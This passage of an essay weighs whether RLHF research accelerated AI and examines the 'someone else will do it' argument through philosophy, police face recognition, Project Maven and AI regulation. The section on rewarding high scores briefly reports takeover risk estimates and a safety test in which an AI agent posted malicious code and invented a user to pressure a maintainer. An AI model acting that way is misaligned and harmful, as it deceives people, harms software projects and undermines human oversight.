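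By October 2023 Christiano had moved partly towards his critics' view. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, he said that ChatGPT's publicity had probably been "net negative", because slower progress was good on balance. He thought it did much less harm than speeding up AI in general, since ChatGPT had also prompted governments to start preparing. He guessed that if AI had slowed by a year at that point, half or two-thirds of the delay would have disappeared later as researchers caught up on easy improvements. He still believed that alignment research had reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more than enough to make up for the lost time.

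Christiano also told Patel that anyone who wants slower progress only to leave more time for alignment research can't coherently conclude that alignment research does net harm. That claim is too strong, because an alignment project that speeds up AI by four weeks takes that time from every other alignment researcher. If the project contributes less than they would have done in those weeks, it leaves alignment worse off. He argued more persuasively that making AI less reliable is an inefficient way to slow it down. Someone who wants a slowdown would do better to restrict computing power first.

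### Bigger models for the sake of RLHF

RLHF may have sped up AI more by giving OpenAI researchers a reason to scale up language models than through ChatGPT. In a conversation among its co-founders that Anthropic published in 2024, Dario Amodei recalled the group's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He described RLHF on top of language models as "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another co-founder said the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI's progress, so that people would take safety seriously.

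Helping to scale up language models would be a different and possibly much larger externality than RLHF itself. GPT-3 showed the whole industry what bigger models could do, and Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected investment more than the step to ChatGPT. Christiano said in the 2023 exchange that the best argument for harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models, not about RLHF. If Amodei's recollection is accurate, the two are hard to separate, because those people were training large models partly to do RLHF.

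The recollection deserves some skepticism, because the founders of a company that sells large models have an interest in remembering a safety motive for building them. "The whole reason" also can't be literally true of OpenAI, where many people wanted larger models for other reasons. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, and that Alec Radford had created the first GPT independently of alignment work. Safety researchers may still have determined how early OpenAI made GPT much bigger. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* blames them for this, and argues that managers who cared about safety and those who didn't all "joined forces to accelerate development".

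### What human feedback does now

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lets readers see what each stage of training after word prediction adds, because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published its model after every stage. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged about 60 on a set of standard tests after supervised training, 64 after training on preferences between answers, and 65 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference training improved conversation much more, raising the win rate from about 12% to 34% on a test that compares a model's replies with another model's.

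So training on preferences added something that imitation had not, which counts against the idea that the two are nearly interchangeable. But another AI model supplied most of the preferences, and the team trained on them directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The comparison between two answers seems to be what helps, and it no longer has to come from a person.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can do far more than it did for Tülu 3. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it rewarded for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and for setting out its work in the required format. This training used no human examples or ratings, and it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek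 added supervised examples and, later, training on preferences to make the answers more helpful and less harmful. Most of the gain in mathematical ability came from the checkable problems rather than the preference training.

If that newer training developed from RLHF, the safety researchers of 2017 may have sped up AI by much more than either side guessed. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a modified version of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and it keeps the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI's early RLHF projects also required a lot of new software for training language models and gave its staff years of practice.

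The basic idea is older, however. In 2013 DeepMind's programs were learning to play Atari games from the score, and by 2015 researchers at Facebook were using reinforcement learning to improve a network's translations according to an automatic measure of quality. OpenAI tested the algorithm later used to train InstructGPT on simulated robots and games before anyone applied it to language models. RLHF replaced calculated scores with human judgement, and training on checkable problems returns to calculated scores. RLHF probably contributed tools and experience more than the idea itself, and may have brought later methods forward by some months.

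### Rewarding high scores

Christiano has recently warned about this whole family of methods. In September 2026 he joined the board of the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". He thought this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents had shown the danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

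Two months later Christiano sounded more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for getting a high score and doesn't teach it to want to help. Christiano's example was a safety test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project, then invented a user to pressure the project's maintainer. In a second interview, also called *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and called on AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft.

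None of this is a retraction, because Christiano already expected simple RLHF to run into these problems before he joined OpenAI. One of his reasons for building it was to let researchers watch it fail in weak systems first, which they can now do. But the warning changes the 2023 calculation. If a takeover within a year is as likely as he thinks, the weeks lost to ChatGPT matter more than they seemed to when he expected powerful AI to be further away. Neither he nor Habryka seems to have published a new estimate of how many weeks were lost.

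Some people in AI safety think it is unethical to do any technical work for OpenAI, because the company will turn it into progress on capabilities. One of them, replying to Christiano's statement, still called his place on the board defensible. RLHF is the obvious precedent for the fear about technical work, but one example can't show that all safety work would end the same way.

### Comparisons that would isolate RLHF

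Researchers could settle some of this by experiment. They could take three copies of one base model, spend the same amount on human labour for each, and train one on written examples, another on the answers reviewers liked best, and the third by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar for InstructGPT, and raters preferred the RLHF version to a supervised one of the same size. But those raters judged by much the same standard that RLHF had trained the model to meet. A fairer test would also measure each model's knowledge and reasoning, and how badly it behaves when people try to provoke it.

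A company could test whether RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck by randomly assigning new customers to one of these models, with the same chat interface, and measuring how many return and pay. If the supervised model kept nearly as many customers, Christiano would be right that the interface and the underlying model explain most of ChatGPT's success. Habryka would be right if customers left or the company had to withdraw the supervised model after a scandal like Sydney's. A similar experiment could test whether training on checkable problems depends on RLHF by training models with and without an earlier RLHF stage.

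Such experiments can measure what RLHF adds to a model, but not when another lab would have developed it. The best evidence on that is probably in company records from before December 2022. If Google or Meta had plans and a budget for RLHF by then, and the people behind those plans had never worked with the OpenAI team, Christiano's group probably brought it forward by months rather than years. Plans that labs made after ChatGPT's release aren't useful evidence, because by then everybody knew that the method worked.

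## If someone else will build it anyway

People who work on systems they dislike often defend themselves by pointing to whoever would replace them. The full argument goes:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. That person will do it no better than I would, and perhaps worse.
3. So my refusal achieves nothing, or does harm.
4. So I should take the job and improve the system from the inside.

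Christiano's critics used premise 1 against him, arguing that others would have developed RLHF anyway. The premise is a factual claim about whether a worker can be replaced, and its truth depends on the job. Step 3 also assumes that refusing can do good only by stopping the work, and step 4 assumes that one insider can change the work.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known test in 1973, in *Utilitarianism for and against*, a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's work is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen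 on them either, but says that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research along faster.

Premises 1 and 2 are true in the story. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, will say that George should obviously accept. On this view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility.

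Williams thinks the utilitarian leaves out the commitments people build their lives around, which for George include opposition to these weapons. The utilitarian expects him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome. Williams says this turns George into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the decision the utilitarian calculation produces. He calls it an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

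A utilitarian can't easily fix this by counting the misery George would feel in the job. If taking the job is right, his guilt is irrational, and a consistent utilitarian shouldn't give it much weight.

Williams concludes that George would be wrong to accept, but he doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a second case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams suspects that the utilitarian is right that Jim should shoot. He gives no rule for telling the cases apart, though he asks how much it matters that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim.

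The integrity argument gives George a reason to refuse even if his refusal prevents nothing. It therefore doesn't depend on premise 1, but it also can't reassure anyone who wants fewer weapons. It gives a chemist who has never cared about weapons no reason to refuse. It applies more naturally to a company's engineers than to the company, which has policies but no convictions to betray.

### Glover on the side effects of refusing

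Jonathan Glover answered Williams two years later in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He accepts that consequences decide what is right, but doubts that people who use the replacement argument have counted them all.

Some people who say that their act makes no difference mean that it makes a very small one. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act is responsible for a hundredth of it. So an engineer who is one of 100 people improving a police face matcher can't count their share of any harm as zero.

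This doesn't answer the older chemist, because the villagers would lose the same lunch if another bandit took every bean the first one left. When someone else would do the work anyway, Glover looks at side effects. George might find more useful research to do instead, whereas the rival probably wouldn't choose work for its social value. Refusing on principle would slightly lower the standing of weapons research among George's colleagues and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as he dared, but Glover thinks this would require constant deceit, which would be hard to confine to one part of his life.

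These effects may be too small to settle the matter. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. He also rejects the idea that people should avoid taking part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences, since others may suffer as a result. But he admires people who refuse to take part, and says their acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

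Glover pays particular attention to spirals, in which one person's choice affects the next person's. For example, a small party that gains votes looks more electable, so it gains more. Similarly, people who hold a currency lose confidence in it when others stop buying it. If refusals spread like this, the first one may matter a great deal even though it stops nothing by itself. But it is hard to know in advance where a spiral will begin, so anyone who refuses can claim to be starting one.

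### Degrees of complicity

Suppose that George takes the job and changes nothing. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, would still call him complicit, because he contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits. They treat complicity as a matter of degree. A contribution is definitely essential if every way the wrong could happen requires it, and potentially essential if only some do. A back-up assassin makes no difference when the partner's first shot kills the victim, but is still potentially essential because the partner's gun might have jammed. Since people have to decide before they know the outcome, Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what was likely at the time.

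A contribution's centrality is the share of the possible routes to the wrong, weighted by probability, on which the contribution is necessary. Suppose three companies could sell a police force a face recognition system, and one of them is deciding whether to do so. Each of the other two has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the other. The first company's sale is necessary only if both rivals refuse, so its centrality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Someone else would therefore probably have sold the system, which reduces the company's part in the wrong but does not remove it.

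*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, writes the blame for a complicit act as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility for the robbery, and so deserves no blame. The extent of a person's contribution depends on how central the act is to the wrong, how close it is to the wrong, and whether anyone can reverse it. Someone who wants the wrong to succeed also deserves more blame than someone who does the same work reluctantly.

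The summary applies the distinctions to face recognition. A researcher who improves an algorithm contributes to later harm but may not be to blame for it. A consultant who installs a system so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people takes part in the wrong itself.

The formula is more a rough guide than a calculation, since nobody has units for badness or purpose. But it does show that the replacement argument leaves something out. Even if George is right to take the job because his rival would do worse, he is still choosing a lesser evil, and Lepora and Goodin want him to recognise it as an evil.

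### After the 2020 withdrawals

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from police face recognition within four days of one another in June 2020. Most police departments already bought the technology from lesser-known firms, as Pisani reported a year later, so they didn't have to wait for replacements. Microsoft had no face recognition contracts with local American police, according to *Defund Facial Recognition*, so its refusal left no work for a rival to take over.

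Clearview AI was the most prominent alternative. More than 600 law enforcement agencies began using it in the year before the withdrawals, and in 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. Its terms were worse for the public in one respect, because it copied people's photographs from the internet without asking them. This fits premise 2, but Clearview was growing before the three companies withdrew, and its totals don't show how many of its customers would otherwise have used Amazon.

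IBM had promised less than many people thought. IBM (2020) told Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a British government biometrics platform, with plans for face matching by immigration officials and police. IBM said the platform was not a general-purpose product and did not involve mass surveillance.

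Amazon's one-year moratorium has now lasted more than six years. The company extended it in 2021, and the May 2026 terms of its cloud business, AWS, still bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The FBI has nonetheless used Rekognition. Amazon says the moratorium only ever covered police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies breaking its promise.

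The moratorium doesn't cover armies either. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for Rekognition to analyse. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents don't show that the software determined any particular arrest. In November 2026 a group of Amazon workers petitioned the company to stop such sales (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*).

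Microsoft still had its ban on use "by or for U.S. police departments" in place in July 2025. It also refused a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Finding out whether that department got the technology from another supplier would directly test premise 1, but Microsoft didn't name the department.

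These refusals have lasted longer than sceptics might have expected, but none of them stopped American police from using face recognition. They also covered fewer customers than the headlines suggested. A company gives up very little by refusing only buyers it hardly sells to, and its refusal is weak evidence of what would happen if a major supplier withdrew.

### Cities that banned it

San Francisco passed the first American city ban on police use of facial recognition in May 2019, and about a dozen other places followed within two years. The bans applied to every vendor, so a police department couldn't get around them by changing supplier, but it could still ask another department for help. In 2024 The Washington Post found that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received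 the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020, and some seemed to produce matches.

This is replacement, but on a small scale as far as anyone knows. If reporters found only a tenth of Austin's searches, the true number would be 130 in about four years, probably far fewer than a department of that size would run with its own system. Asking a neighbouring department takes time and leaves emails that a journalist can obtain. So a ban can prevent most searches even if police sometimes get around it, contrary to the all-or-nothing view of replacement in premise 1.

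In some places, repeal weakened bans more than evasion did. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission to use face recognition, which amounted to a ban. A year later, the state allowed them to use it under set conditions. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council let police use it to investigate violent offences. The new rules allowed only searches for specific suspects, but The Washington Post later found that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025. California let its three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

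Most of the bans also apply only to government, not to private companies, and no city can bind the federal government, as Mic's *Slacker's Syllabus* points out. Some places have since gone further. In May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using face recognition after the supermarket chain Wegmans disclosed its own use (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*). The movement has neither spread everywhere nor collapsed, so it is weak evidence for a spiral in either direction.

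### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is closer to George's case. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage automatically, and hired Google to help. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract expire the following March. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

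Other companies took over Google's work on Maven within months. By the end of 2019 reporters had identified Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military, as Google's successor. Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had taken on Maven work worth about $50 million in total. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract for Maven software worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By then a military official had told Bloomberg that Maven's software was helping to choose targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

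Premise 1 was therefore true of Maven. Premise 2 is harder to judge. Like the rival chemist, Palantir wanted the work and had no objection to weapons, but nobody can say how Google's version would have differed. If Google had kept the contract under protest, it might have insisted on stricter limits, or it might have built better targeting software sooner.

The refusal had some of the side effects Glover expected. Over the following months, workers at Amazon and Microsoft wrote similar letters about sales to police and the army. Google also dropped out of bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

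Then the norm weakened. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to the American military that November. Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead it. It looks as if each company found it easier to drop a restriction once its rivals had. The war in Ukraine, rivalry with China and larger military budgets could also explain the changes, because they affected all the companies at once.

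### What the European Union prohibits

The EU's AI Act binds companies and public bodies whether or not they agree with it. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty to similar effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
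- building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition, or similar identification, by police in public places

Many of these bans have exceptions. Employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The ban on predicting crime doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about criminal activity. A pretrial score built on past convictions would probably fall outside the ban and count as "high-risk". The Act requires testing, documentation and oversight for high-risk systems, so the EU has mostly chosen to fix such scores rather than ban them.

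The exceptions for live face recognition are the most disputed. Police may use it to look for victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing this. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, so a system like the British national database would be legal in the EU if it met the other rules. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

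Cameras bought for the exceptions can do everything the rule forbids. An abolitionist would say that the prohibition leaves the infrastructure in place, and da Hora's complaint that rare cases are used to justify permanent systems also applies. But requiring approval makes each use more expensive, and added expense helped rules weaken the death penalty.

The EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and penalties followed that August. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, including the police. Many governments missed the deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. No regulator seems to have published a fine under Article 5 yet.

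An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, far below the EU AI Act's threshold for live face recognition, so identifying marchers live would appear to be illegal. The government could argue that searching the footage afterwards was legal. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June, and the police then said they wouldn't pursue the participants, so public defiance seems to have protected the marchers more than Article 5 did.

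Another weakness is that a rule covering every company may be impossible to enforce against one with no assets in Europe. Before the AI Act applied, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands had fined Clearview more than €90 million under data protection law. Clearview argued that it had no business in the EU, and the campaign group noyb complained in 2025 that the company had ignored the regulators. Article 5 also doesn't stop European firms from selling abroad, as France's Idemia has done in Britain.

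### One refusal and a rule for everyone

A lone refusal leaves a gap that rivals can profit from filling, and a binding rule can take away the profit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual reasoning for racing to build powerful AI as a game between two countries. The first number in each cell is the first country's payoff, and the second number is the second country's:

| | Second country holds back | Second country races |
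|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second country holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same payoffs apply to the second country, so racing is better for each country whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

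Now suppose that a treaty takes 3 points from any country that races. Racing then yields 1 or −1, so holding back is better whatever the other country does. Any penalty above 2 has this effect if it is certain to be applied. If inspectors catch only one in ten countries that race, the penalty has to exceed 20. The treaty works without making either country more scrupulous, so a refusal to build that fails when one country tries it alone can succeed when a law binds everyone.

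Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this game describes the real situation. They think racing would endanger the winner too and make a rival more likely to race. If they are right, a country may gain by holding back even without a treaty, and cooperation is easier than the table suggests.

George's own field shows how much enforcement matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that member countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The treaty didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining, but most governments no longer offer the job that George's friend said would always exist. Without the treaty, individual chemists could not have achieved that just by refusing it.

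A rule also gives those who break it less of an excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because it makes others more likely to refuse. In the earlier example, the company's sale had a centrality of 25% because each rival had an even chance of refusing. If a law made each rival 95% likely to refuse, the centrality would rise to about 90%.

Campaigners who want to abolish police face recognition have understood from the start that a change of supplier would leave the police with the technology. When Amazon extended its moratorium, ACLU (2021) called for an end to police use "regardless which company is selling it". ACLU's *How Face Recognition Fuels Racist Systems of Policing and Immigration* (2021) described any moratorium as a temporary solution and warned that technology companies wanted federal law to override city bans.

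Supporters of an AI moratorium reason the same way. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies wouldn't agree quickly. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company within months. This is what we would expect from the table when nothing binds the players.

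Abolitionists want to end a practice for good, while many supporters of a moratorium would lift it once researchers could show that powerful AI was safe. A moratorium can still serve both groups. *Defund Facial Recognition* favours government moratoria as a step "on the road to its abolition", and the condition for lifting a moratorium may never be met. For example, Microsoft's ban on sales to police was supposed to end when Congress passed a national law, which it still hasn't done.

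That delay also shows how hard it is to get collective refusal. Democrats first proposed a federal moratorium on face recognition in 2020 and reintroduced it in September 2026. The bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and make some grants to states conditional on matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). During those six years, police could keep buying face recognition wherever no state or local law stopped them.

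Companies that ask for regulation may also want a law that permits sales. In 2020 Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. EFF, a digital rights group, took this as a sign that Amazon still thought police could use face recognition safely. A Microsoft employee wrote a Washington State law on face recognition that, according to *Defund Facial Recognition*, does almost nothing to limit government use. A weak law can entrench a system more firmly than a voluntary pause because it gives every supplier official approval.

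### Influence from the inside

Critics of refusal worry that it leaves the work to the people who care least about its dangers. Maven gives some support to this worry, and so do Amazon's terms, which require law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition in criminal investigations to publicly describe how they use it and what safeguards they have. A less careful supplier might set no such conditions. If every scrupulous company withdraws and no law follows, police may end up with worse software and fewer conditions on its use.

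But a supplier can improve how its system is used only if it can see that use and stop it. When reporters asked about the photographs of Palestinians, AWS said it could not see what its customers were doing. An engineer faces the same problem if they join a weapons project to make it more humane and then learn that a different team sets the rules for its use. Before accepting premise 4, someone in George's position should ask which decisions the job controls and whether anyone in that job has ever changed them.

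The other worry is that the job will change the person who takes it. Glover's slow-working chemist has to deceive his employer every day, and a more honest chemist will want to do the work well. Colleagues become friends, people take on mortgages that depend on their salaries, and each compromise makes the next one seem smaller. According to a review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise*, the two hope to make people notice their complicity before "a damaging path dependency has set in". One precaution is to write down, before taking the job, what would make one resign, and to give the list to someone outside the organization.

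There is little good evidence on whether joining an AI company changes people's views. People who join to make these companies safer often come to think better of them, but they may have learned something true, and the people who stayed away may have been more hostile to begin with. A fairer study would follow applicants who narrowly got such jobs and applicants who narrowly missed them, and ask both groups every year what they would refuse to build. If joining changes people, the two groups' answers should increasingly differ.

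People can also refuse from inside a company. The Google employees who ended the Maven contract had influence because the company needed them and they could threaten to leave. Outsiders had criticised military AI for years, but the Pentagon had not lost a supplier as a result. Someone who takes a job intending to refuse particular projects may therefore achieve more than someone who never applies, provided that enough colleagues join them and they still want to refuse when such a project comes up.
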